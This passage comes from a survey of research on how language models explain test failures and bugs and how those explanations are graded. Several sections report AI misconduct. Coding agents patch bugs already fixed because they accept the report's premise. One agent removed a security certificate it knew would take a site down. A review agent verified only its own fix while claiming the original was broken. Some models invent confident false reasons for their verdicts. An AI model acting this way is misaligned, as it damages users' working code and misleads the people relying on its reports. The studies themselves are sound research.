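helpfulness rate = H / (H + N)      = 51 / 81  = 63.0%
```

The abstract of the Auto-Diagnose paper reports that developers found the tool "Not helpful" in only 5.8% of cases. That figure is low largely because it counts 436 "please fix" clicks from reviewers, which make the total more than six times as large without adding any "Not helpful" votes. Among the code authors, who had to get the test to pass, 37% of votes were negative. Google's guideline is that a tool's not-helpful rate should stay below 10%. Given the code authors' votes, Auto-Diagnose needed at least 220 "please fix" clicks to meet it.

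A reviewer who clicks "please fix" on the diagnosis presumably wants the author to use it, since the failed test has its own "please fix" button. But the reviewer may not have checked whether the diagnosis is right, and the paper describes no button for reviewers who think the author should ignore it.

The measure comes from static analysis, an older kind of tool that automatically checks code without running it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google system that posts the results of these checks. Its formula divides the number of "not useful" clicks by the total number of "not useful" clicks, "please fix" clicks and clicks that apply a suggested fix. A rate of 10% or more put a checker on probation. A reviewer can often confirm a typical finding, such as an unused variable or a style violation, by looking at the line, but may need an hour to confirm why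 an integration test timed out.

Sadowski and colleagues call clicks an imperfect measure because developers often fix a problem before a reviewer sees it, ignore findings they dislike, or click by accident. They still found clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", which they wanted to limit. They deliberately let developers decide what counts as a false alarm, so a wrong warning didn't count as one if the suggested change made the code easier to read. That makes sense for a style checker but not for diagnoses, because an explanation can be pleasant and plausible and still name the wrong cause.

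Few Auto-Diagnose runs received feedback. The 517 clicks amount to 0.23% of runs, or about one in 435. The 81 votes from authors amount to about one in 2,800. Nobody knows how the people who gave no feedback judged their findings, or whether they read them.

Ziftci and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% helpful and 90% successful to people reporting bad experiences more often than good ones, which may well be part of the explanation. They also point out that Auto-Diagnose ranks 14th in helpfulness among 370 tools in the review system, many of which run simple fixed checks, so 63% is good for that system. But the lenient criterion could produce the same gap, because an author who gets a wrong conclusion with one useful log line may reasonably click "not helpful". Some authors also want more than a diagnosis. One developer who found the summaries helpful still said the tool should supply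 the fix.

Feedback of this kind can also lower Auto-Diagnose's ratings for correctly reporting that it needs more logs, because the author sees at once that the finding doesn't help. A confident wrong diagnosis may get no feedback, or even a "please fix", until someone tests it.

### Developers' ratings of explanations

Researchers can use a survey to collect an opinion on every explanation they show. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*, Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software. They invited 811 developers to judge explanations of ten failed runs from JavaScript projects, and 31 took part. Each participant saw the log next to the explanation. More than half of the participants had over 11 years of experience.

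The researchers first tried three openly available models, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, on 348 logs. Five developers rated the results, and Llama 3 with one worked example in the prompt did best, so the survey used its explanations. All three are now far behind the best models.

The study covers four qualities. An explanation is correct if it matches the system's actual behaviour, concise if it contains only what is essential, and clear if a developer can easily understand it. It is actionable if a developer can carry out its steps without further help. Participants rated ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of ratings that agreed with six of them, in shortened form:

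| Statement about the explanation | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Reflects the details and context of the failure | 83% |
| Accurately diagnoses the failure | 78% |
| Is unlikely to mislead | 78% |
| Communicates the failure clearly | 83% |
| Outlines the next steps | 83% |
| Addresses my needs without being too general | 75% |

The statement about being too general received the least agreement of all ten. One participant said a Google search is better if the steps are too general.

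Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues derived actionability from two open questions about what makes an explanation valuable and what could improve it. They have no overall score for it. In 27% of answers, the largest group, developers asked for context, such as links to documentation or the names of two conflicting libraries. Specific content, usable instructions and brevity each made up 18%, and clarity 16%. These figures show what developers want, but not how often Llama 3 provided it.

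Ratings of correctness were higher and more consistent for short logs than for long ones, where details often obscured the important message. The paper gives no separate figures for the two groups, so the size of the drop is unknown. Its abstract reports over 80% agreement for small or simple logs, but the percentages in the results section seem to cover all ten logs. Ratings of clarity and conciseness showed no significant difference between simple logs and complex ones with cryptic error codes and tangled events.

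The scores also depended on who was rating. Participants who worked with automated build and test systems as a main activity gave a median of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the others. The second group had only about six people, but a gap of 1.3 points on a five-point scale is large. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with the known cause of each failure, so the ratings reflect only what developers believed after reading a log.

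Raters still disagree about explanations from more recent models. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, used GPT-5.4 to explain two real failures in the nightly tests of Westermo, a Swedish maker of network devices. Six practitioners rated four reports on six qualities, including correctness, clarity and usefulness. For five of the six qualities, the ratings ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. The root-cause section sometimes only repeated error messages from the evidence section.

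The Westermo practitioners nevertheless considered the evidence section one of the most valuable parts. It led them to the relevant log entries, which were useful even when they rejected the proposed cause. This partly justifies Google's decision to accept a single good log line. But *LLM-based Log Analysis* (Hailu and Gupta, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners at Bosch, who judged a similar tool's answers partly by whether they identified the precise root cause.

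A wrong conclusion can also make good evidence less useful. The Westermo practitioners warned that a plausible but false diagnosis keeps influencing an investigation after the developer has put the report aside. If a report describes part of the log as normal, one of them said, "you might not even think about looking there". In the example, a developer who reads that `orders` started normally may spend the afternoon investigating the disk error in `cache`.

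## Explanations of bugs that do not exist

The studies described so far covered real failures, which assistants often misdiagnosed because they lacked evidence. But an assistant can also explain a bug in code that has none. This can happen when a developer asks for a review before anything has failed, or when a test fails because the test itself is wrong. A developer who asks an assistant to find, explain and fix the bug is assuming that there is one. If the assistant answers as if there is, its explanation will be false even when it has all the code it needs.

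### Jin and Chen's three prompts

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often this happens. They paired a correct and a buggy version of more than 700 short Python programs from QuixBugs and two larger collections, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Five models saw one version at a time, together with a written requirement, and judged whether the program met it. They couldn't run the code. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

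- "Direct" asks only for YES or NO.
- "Direct+Explain" also asks for a short reason.
- "Full" asks for the verdict first. If the verdict is NO, the model must then explain the problem, referring to particular lines or behaviours, and supply corrected code.

The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Direct | Direct+Explain | Full |
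|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28% | 27% | 35% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42% | 43% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 46% | 37% | 62% |
| Average | 42% | 51% | 61% |

All five models rejected more correct programs under Full than under Direct. Asking only for a reason had mixed effects, and Mistral rejected fewer programs with it. With the longer prompt, the models caught a few more bugs, accepting an average of 7.9% of buggy programs, down from 11.5%. But false rejections rose by 19 percentage points, so the longer prompt mainly made the models stricter.

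Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half (48%) were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example input to show the error. In another 14% the model invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a boundary error such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these explanations therefore sound like reports of ordinary bugs, so a developer can't dismiss them as matters of taste.

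Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of these cases it answered NO and then argued that the code was fine. Gemini mostly did the reverse, answering YES and then describing a defect.

### Matching the reason to the known bug

Jin and Chen also checked the explanations of real bugs. Each buggy program was labeled with a bug type, such as "missing logic" or "value misuse", and a symptom, such as incorrect output or a program that never ends. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, they used GPT-4o to compare the model's explanation with these two labels. The explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and collection, but matched the bug type in only 38% to 75%.

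The symptom score is easy to earn. "Incorrect output" fits most bugs, so even a generic explanation can match it. The bug-type score has the opposite problem, as one of Jin and Chen's own examples shows. A function counts the digits of a number by removing the last digit in each round of a loop:

```
while n != 12:    # should be: while n != 0
```

The model pointed to this condition and correctly traced the input 12345, for which the loop stops too early, at 12. But the explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic, while the label was "value misuse", even though a developer would still have found the faulty line.

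The explanation contains a mistake that neither score reflects. The model claims that the loop also stops too early for 11223305, but with that input the loop never ends, because n never equals 12. Instead, n shrinks to 11, then 1, then 0, and stays at 0. The evaluation still marked the model's stated symptom, incorrect output, as correct.

### Using the proposed fix as a check

A false explanation may be hard to refute by reading it, but the fix that comes with it can be run. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. It applies when a model answers NO and proposes a fix, and it runs both the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests. It also runs them on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

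- If both programs pass and behave the same on the extra inputs, the fix was unnecessary and the verdict changes to YES.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken working code, and the verdict also changes to YES.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the NO stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests as feedback. If that settles nothing, the NO stands.

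The filter cut the average false rejection rate under Full from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. In most cases, the models accepted buggy programs slightly more often with the filter, because some bugs don't show up in the tests. The filter only helps developers who have suitable tests, and the benchmarks' tests may be better than those available for new code.

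### The replication and its audit

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment on six newer models, using the same programs and the same three prompts, plus Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Before scoring the models, Farrag checked the labels that marked each program as correct or buggy and found many of them unreliable.

The MBPP tests in Jin and Chen's published code never ran. In outline, each looked like this:

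```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(...) == ...
    assert candidate(...) == ...
    assert candidate(...) == ...
# nothing calls check
```

Python reads the definition without running the assertions in it, so every program that loads passes, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct failed. On MBPP, the filter had therefore depended only on the generated inputs.

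The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the Full prompt includes an instruction to ignore. In 28 of them, correcting the indentation left no known defect. A model that followed the instruction and accepted such a program was marked wrong.

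Farrag ran the programs against stronger public tests where these existed and kept 424 correct and 612 buggy ones. Farrag also searched for inputs on which the "correct" programs fail, and found real defects in 79 of them, almost one in five. One of these programs is supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The benchmark would count a model's correct rejection of this program as a false rejection.

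In 29 of the 79 programs, the only defect occurs at a numeric limit, such as when a number is too large for a Java integer, and a reviewer might reasonably accept that. But Farrag's systematic check of rejected programs found 39 new defects, 29 of which a model's explanation had already identified. Some of the 4,190 "false" reasons that Jin and Chen sorted were therefore probably true.

### How often current models reject correct code

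The next table shows false rejection on the audited set, before Farrag removed the 79 defective programs. The last column compares verdicts on the same programs, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Direct+Explain | Full | Rise from Direct to Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 8.3 |
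| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 7.8 |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 5.4 |

Every model again became stricter. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise runs from 4.0 to 6.7 points. Farrag had decided in advance that a rise of five points would justify changing the prompt. The interval includes five, so the result doesn't settle whether the effect is that large. With the corrected labels, false rejection was 3.7% under Direct and 5.9% under Full, a rise of 2.2 points. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

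The bad labels explain only part of the difference from the original study. With Jin and Chen's own labels and scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the correct programs under the Full prompt, compared with 60.7% for the older ones. Full multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 in the replication, so its relative effect hardly changed. The newer models make far fewer false rejections to begin with, so a similar proportional increase affects fewer programs.

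Stronger models rejected even fewer correct programs. Under Full, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. A similar pair of Qwen models rejected 9.4% and 18.4%.

### What the explanation and fix add

The two prompts caught almost the same share of bugs, about 99%, but Full also produced an explanation and a fix. Farrag had model judges compare 3,643 explanations of real bugs with the change that introduced each bug. The judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified that change. The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases, and in 85.1% of cases with the strongest test suites.

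The 99.5% doesn't contradict Jin and Chen's 38% to 75%, because Farrag's judges assessed whether the explanation identified the change, regardless of what it called the type of bug. In a demanding check, the judges also rejected all 30 explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame an unchanged line in the same program. However, no humans graded the explanations, and an explanation can identify the right change and still be wrong about some of its effects, as with the digit counter.

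Of 406 fixes proposed after a model rejected code that counted as correct, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. The figure was 28.9% for programs that still counted as correct after the search for defects. But some fixes exposed a real bug. Farrag examined 82 cases in which the fix and the original program gave different outputs on a generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 cases, and in 57 of those it supported the fix's output.

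This also made Jin and Chen's filter look less effective. It reversed 62 of 195 rejections of "correct" Python programs, or 32%, compared with more than half in the original study. When Farrag left out the programs with known defects, it reversed 30 of 58, or 52%. The filter worked about as well with only the examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmark's hidden tests, which is encouraging for developers who have no hidden tests.

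Farrag used the corrected rates to estimate what a team would get from 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy:

| Per 100 submissions | Direct | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Bugs located by the explanation | none | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

For short programs, two extra false alarms seem acceptable in exchange for nine working fixes, at least if a developer reads the answers. An automated check that uses only the verdict gets the extra false alarms without benefiting from the fixes. Even with a false-rejection rate of 5.9%, about a third of Full's rejections concern correct code, because correct programs are much more common than buggy ones. If 30 of the 100 submissions are buggy, the share falls to 12%.

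A developer can test a rejection by running the submitted program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Farrag found that OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra and with permission to run Python, rarely ran this test. It rejected 18% of the correct HumanEval programs. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A successful run of the fix doesn't show that the original was broken.

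### Reasons before the verdict

Asking for an explanation makes judgments worse in Jin and Chen's study, even though models often do better when they reason first. The prompts request the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model reasons privately beforehand, the explanation comes too late to change the verdict and can only justify it.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models review code more accurately when they give the reason before the verdict. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs written in Verilog. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs wrongly rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. For three models that normally give short answers, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help when the verdict still came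 first, but combining that instruction with the reason-first format raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

In 15 answers that gave the verdict before the reason, the explanation contradicted the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 called a design correct, then worked out in its explanation that the design computed XOR instead of the required XNOR, and concluded that it was buggy. When the reason came first, the models got all 15 right.

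Mahmud also examined the explanations models gave when they correctly rejected buggy designs. According to model judges, 94% of these explanations named the real defect, but the weaker models sometimes rejected a design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. Two models rejected a design with a faulty reset because of a language construct that is legal, and never mentioned the reset.

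Most of the bugs in Mahmud's study came from code that language models had written. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 such bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, each made by changing a single operator or value. Many of the bugs in Farrag's study were also planted, so the 99% figure may be too high for bugs that arise naturally.

### Repair rate and damage rate

One unnecessary fix may do little harm, but some tools search for bugs, patch the code and search again until they find nothing more. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied this loop on 800 C++ submissions to programming contests. The model saw only the current version of the program, with no tests and no record of earlier edits. Two numbers describe each round:

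- The repair rate α is the probability that an incorrect program is correct after the next round.
- The damage rate β is the probability that a correct program is incorrect after the next round.

A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. The researchers used two small, older models, which either rewrote the whole file or made one edit per round. These are the rates with some randomness in the models' output (a temperature of 0.7):

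| Model and type of edit | Program at the start | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit | correct | 0.020 | 0.216 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit | incorrect | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | correct | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | incorrect | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit | correct | 0.005 | 0.190 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | correct | 0.008 | 0.016 |

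The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in every row, but the full results include exceptions. For example, without randomness, Gemini's whole-file edits to initially incorrect programs had a repair rate of 0.101 and a damage rate of 0.073.

If the rates stay constant, they determine where the loop ends up. Let p be the share of correct programs. After one more round, the share is

```
p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α
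```

The first term counts the correct programs that survive and the second the incorrect ones that the model repairs. The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that pβ = (1 − p)α. Solving for p gives α/(α + β). For the first row of the table, this is

```
0.020 / (0.020 + 0.216) = 0.085
```

If all the programs were correct at the start, about 78% would be correct after one round, 32% after five and 15% after ten. The share would eventually settle at 8.5%.

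This assumes that every correct program has the same chance of damage in every round, and every incorrect program the same chance of repair. That isn't quite true, because with constant rates the long-run share wouldn't depend on the starting state, yet the second row gives 3.6% instead of 8.5%. The 8.5% therefore illustrates how far the share could fall and is not a forecast.

The same formula gives a break-even point for a single review, without the assumption about later rounds. If the share of correct programs is already above α/(α + β), the review will probably lower it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, provide figures for stronger models. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a second model, or the same one again, reviewed and rewrote them without running any code. The repair and damage rates follow from their counts:

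| Writer and reviewer | Incorrect drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Break-even | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 90% | 72% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 71% | 91% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed by itself | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

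These models repair far more than the two small ones, and their reviews clearly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude's drafts needed little repair, and GPT-5.5 broke more of them than it fixed. The last two repair rates are based on only ten incorrect drafts, so their break-even points are rough estimates.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found loops in which the model repeatedly makes and undoes the same edit. In one, Gemini alternated between `l - k + 1` and `l - k` as the length of part of an address. With each edit, it confidently gave a reason that supported the version it had just removed.

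An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests how such reasons can arise. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on programs it confidently judged buggy with its activity on programs it judged bug-free. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it read a correct program that prints "Hello, World!". The model replied, "This program is correct and contains a bug: it uses a deprecated namespace," although the namespace isn't deprecated. When they subtracted the difference instead, the model accepted a program that prints "Hello, Word!". At least in this small model, an impression that the code is buggy can produce the explanation rather than result from it.

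### Bug reports about working code

Farrag's results come from short functions, each of which fits into one prompt along with its written requirement. In a large repository, the intended behaviour may be spread over documentation, tests and old discussions, and an agent may find only some of the relevant code. Requests also tend to be more leading, because someone who files a bug report asserts that there is a problem, while Jin and Chen asked whether there was one.

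Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports from Python repositories in which the bug had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agents could still change tests and documentation. Five models made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues tried four wordings with two of the models:

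| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unnecessary edits | GPT-5.4 mini, unnecessary edits |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35% | 40% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 44% | 64% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 35% | 53% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 20% | 12% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug wasn't enough to prevent unnecessary patches. Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (80% and 81% of cases), but it left the code alone much more often when the instruction named that as an acceptable result. An agent can therefore correctly conclude that a bug is gone and still write a patch for it. Gloaguen and colleagues call this "task-level sycophancy", since the agent goes along with the premise of the report.

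The better instruction also made the agents more likely to leave a real bug unfixed. When the repository contained an earlier fix that didn't work, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases when given only the report, and in 81% when also given the option to do nothing. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77% to 94%. The agents had trouble telling a working fix from a broken one, so the wording mostly changed which mistake they made.

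In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) found unnecessary patches in 60% to 90% of runs with four other models. Mehta counted every patch, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests and documentation, which may explain some of the difference between their results. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) studied agents' patches to repositories and found that 89% of the unneeded pieces of code changed what the program does.

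Agents also give in when someone blames their finished work for a later problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on tasks where the accusation was false but the agent couldn't disprove it from the files it had. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found no replacement and recognized that removing the certificate would take down the secure site, but removed it anyway.

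Telling an agent to stand firm doesn't solve this, because some complaints are justified. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the agent keeps a list of requirements and records which it has tested before it answers a complaint. If the user complains about a part that has passed its tests, the agent can ask for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting the code. The method cut unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of completed tasks rose from 55% to 70%. On unfinished work, Gemini 3.5 Flash with this method attempted a fix for all 11 valid bug reports, while agents told to stand firm left the code unchanged after more than half of them.

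## Grading by passing patches, text similarity and rating scales

To grade an explanation properly, someone has to compare it with the code and work out whether the stated cause is the real one. That takes time, so researchers often check instead whether the accompanying patch passes the tests, how closely the text resembles a human explanation, or how highly readers rate it.

The gcd function makes a good trial case for all three measures. Its last line, `return gcd(a % b, b)`, should be `return gcd(b, a % b)`. Suppose an assistant supplies exactly that fix with this invented explanation:

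> Answer D. The recursive call computes the wrong value because gcd(a % b, b) is not equal to gcd(a, b). Swapping the arguments restores the correct formula.

The fix is right, but the explanation is false. The two values are equal. The bug is that `b` never changes, so the calls never end.

### Does the patch pass the tests?

In patch grading, a program applies the assistant's patch and runs a set of tests. The score is the share of bugs for which every test passes. A high score is supposed to mean that the assistant understood the bugs, although the explanation isn't used to calculate it.

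The score is only as good as the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from Python projects, and its tests come from the developers' own fixes. Developers write such tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may let other, incorrect patches through. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests in three steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that insists on a detail of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
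2. A program analysis finds the nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has run yet.
3. GPT-5 writes subtly altered versions of the fix that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each one behaves differently from the fix. If an incorrect version passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a test that catches it. If a correct version fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

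At the end of 2025, the 30 best agents on the benchmark had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL client. The new code has to put the password into an environment variable, which must be a string. The original test uses the password "secret", so it doesn't check what happens when the password is a number. The developers' fix converts the password to a string, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, and they passed anyway. Some reviewers might forgive this, since the issue as Yu and colleagues summarize it doesn't mention numeric passwords. But most of the errors were more serious. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only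 part of the problem.

Tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 tasks, the tests required patches to match details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Excluding the 53 tasks would still leave 1,683 rejected patches, about 15%.

Better tests wouldn't expose the faulty explanation in answer D, however, because the patch is correct for every input. Tests of the patched program can't check whether the explanation correctly describes what the program did before the change, and different explanations can lead to the same edit.

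In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this gap in 832 Java bugs from Defects4J. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to write a patch for each bug and new tests that reveal it. A new test was valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fixed version. Such a test specifies precisely when the bug occurs and what should happen instead.

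Even when the patch passed the developers' tests, between 46% and 68% of the new tests written by the model were invalid, depending on the model. Some left out a condition needed to trigger the bug, and others checked for the wrong behaviour. With rates this high, a passing patch is weak evidence that the model understood the bug, although a model can understand a bug and still write a poor test.

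A passing patch is still some evidence that a model understood the bug. All three models wrote valid tests more often alongside passing patches than alongside failing ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 50% and 26%. Grading only by the patch also misses some of what the models understood, since between 26% and 43% of the tests that came with failing patches were valid.

### How closely does the text match a human explanation?

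Another way to grade is to have a person write a reference explanation for each bug and a program compare the assistant's text with it. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Faulty Code with LLM*, did this for FuseFL, a method that asks a model to name the faulty line and explain step by step why it is faulty. The prompt included the test results, a description of the task and a list of suspicious lines. The model was the September 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, so the results are dated.

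The researchers took 324 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course and wrote explanations for all 600 faulty lines. Writing them took about 270 hours, or 27 minutes per line, even though the programs were short and could be understood without knowledge of a larger project.

They compared the texts with BLEURT, a measure built on the language model BERT and trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. BLEURT scores each pair of texts, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means very similar. If a line had several reference explanations, they used the highest score. For the 197 programs where FuseFL's first guess at the faulty line was right, its explanations scored 0.492 on average.

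Widyasari and colleagues found that a low score didn't necessarily mean a wrong explanation. One student's function for sorting people by age contained `biggest - i` where it needed `biggest = i`. The human explanation describes the line as incomplete because it doesn't assign anything to a variable, while FuseFL's explanation attributes the bug to the use of subtraction instead of assignment. Both are correct, yet the score was only 0.32.

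In another program, a loop tried to iterate over a single integer. FuseFL's explanation scored 0.73, but both it and the human explanation add little to Python's own error message. This may be part of a wider pattern. Among the explanations with above-average similarity, roughly 61% concerned programs that crashed, compared with 39% among the rest. A crash comes with an error message, which gives FuseFL and the human the same words to use. If this explains the difference, the score partly measures how well an explanation repeats the symptom.

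The low scores were partly due to a real difference in content. FuseFL often described how to fix the line instead of why it was wrong, which was the focus of the human explanations. That omission may matter to a developer, but a single BLEURT score can't show whether an explanation left out the cause or worded it differently.

Simpler measures count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily without gaps:

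```
precision = words in the sequence / words in the explanation
recall    = words in the sequence / words in the reference
ROUGE-L   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the reference for gcd is "The function never stops because the second argument never changes." Here are the scores of two invented explanations:

| Explanation | Cause | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
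| Each call passes b on unchanged, so it cannot reach 0. | right | 0 | 0.0 |
| The function never stops because the first argument never changes. | wrong | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

The correct explanation shares no words with the reference, while the false one differs from the reference only in a single word, which names the wrong argument. In the failing run, the first argument does change, from 35 to 14, and the function doesn't check it anyway. One of FuseFL's explanations has a similar error, referring to the "current" element of a list where the code uses the previous one.

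Measures based on meaning cope better with paraphrase. *RCEGen* (2025), a paper on explaining bugs from the text of bug reports, used one of them, CodeBERTScore, alongside ROUGE-L. Two senior developers wrote reference explanations for 75 bug reports, and five open models from 2023 and 2024 explained the same bugs. Model judges also rated the correctness of the explanations on the full set of 298 reports:

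| Model | ROUGE-L | CodeBERTScore | Correctness, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.134 | 0.989 | about 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.153 | 0.978 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| OpenCoder | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

DeepSeek-Coder's ROUGE-L score was nine times OpenCoder's, although the judges considered the two about equally correct. It was also higher than the score of Qwen2.5-Coder, the most correct of the three. CodeBERTScore ranked the models more sensibly but scored all of them above 0.94. The paper presents these scores as evidence that the best models' explanations mean nearly the same as the developers'. It is hard to know whether they do without a baseline, such as the score of an explanation written for a different bug.

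Comparing meanings doesn't solve the problem with the false gcd sentence either, because that sentence is about the same function, failure and kind of cause as the reference. Porbeck and colleagues point out that a text can overlap with the reference and still distort the causal link, which is the most important part of a diagnosis.

### How highly do readers rate it?

People or models can instead read the explanation and rate qualities such as clarity or accuracy, usually from 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings for each quality and sometimes combine the averages into one score. This method allows for different wording and can capture whether a text is pleasant to read. But raters need to know about the bug to judge accuracy, while they can judge readability from the text alone.

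Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program* *Fault Localization*, asked ten novice programmers to rate explanations of bugs in 30 short programs from a university's programming platform. Half of the raters had one year of experience and half had three. They used five criteria:

- Readability: the explanation is clear and easy to understand.
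- Usefulness: it helps the reader understand and fix the fault.
- Conciseness: it contains nothing unnecessary.
- Relevance: it addresses the fault directly.
- Accuracy: it is technically correct.

Open and closed models both averaged 4.36 for readability. Closed models scored higher on the other four criteria, with the largest gap, 0.30 points, in conciseness. Comparing readability alone would have missed these differences.

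The study can't show how raters respond to a wrong diagnosis, because Xu and colleagues chose only programs in which both kinds of model had already found the fault. One of them, a student's program for the Fibonacci sequence, stored each new number in `a[1]` instead of `a[i]`. The raters had the correct program next to the faulty one, so they could check the explanation by comparing two lines.

The raters with one year of experience gave higher scores on all five criteria than those with three years. Widyasari and colleagues found a similar difference among the ten programmers who assessed FuseFL's explanations. The less experienced programmers judged 27 of 30 explanations correct, and the more experienced ones judged 23 correct. But in the GitHub Actions study, raters who knew the subject better gave higher ratings. An average rating therefore depends on who took part.

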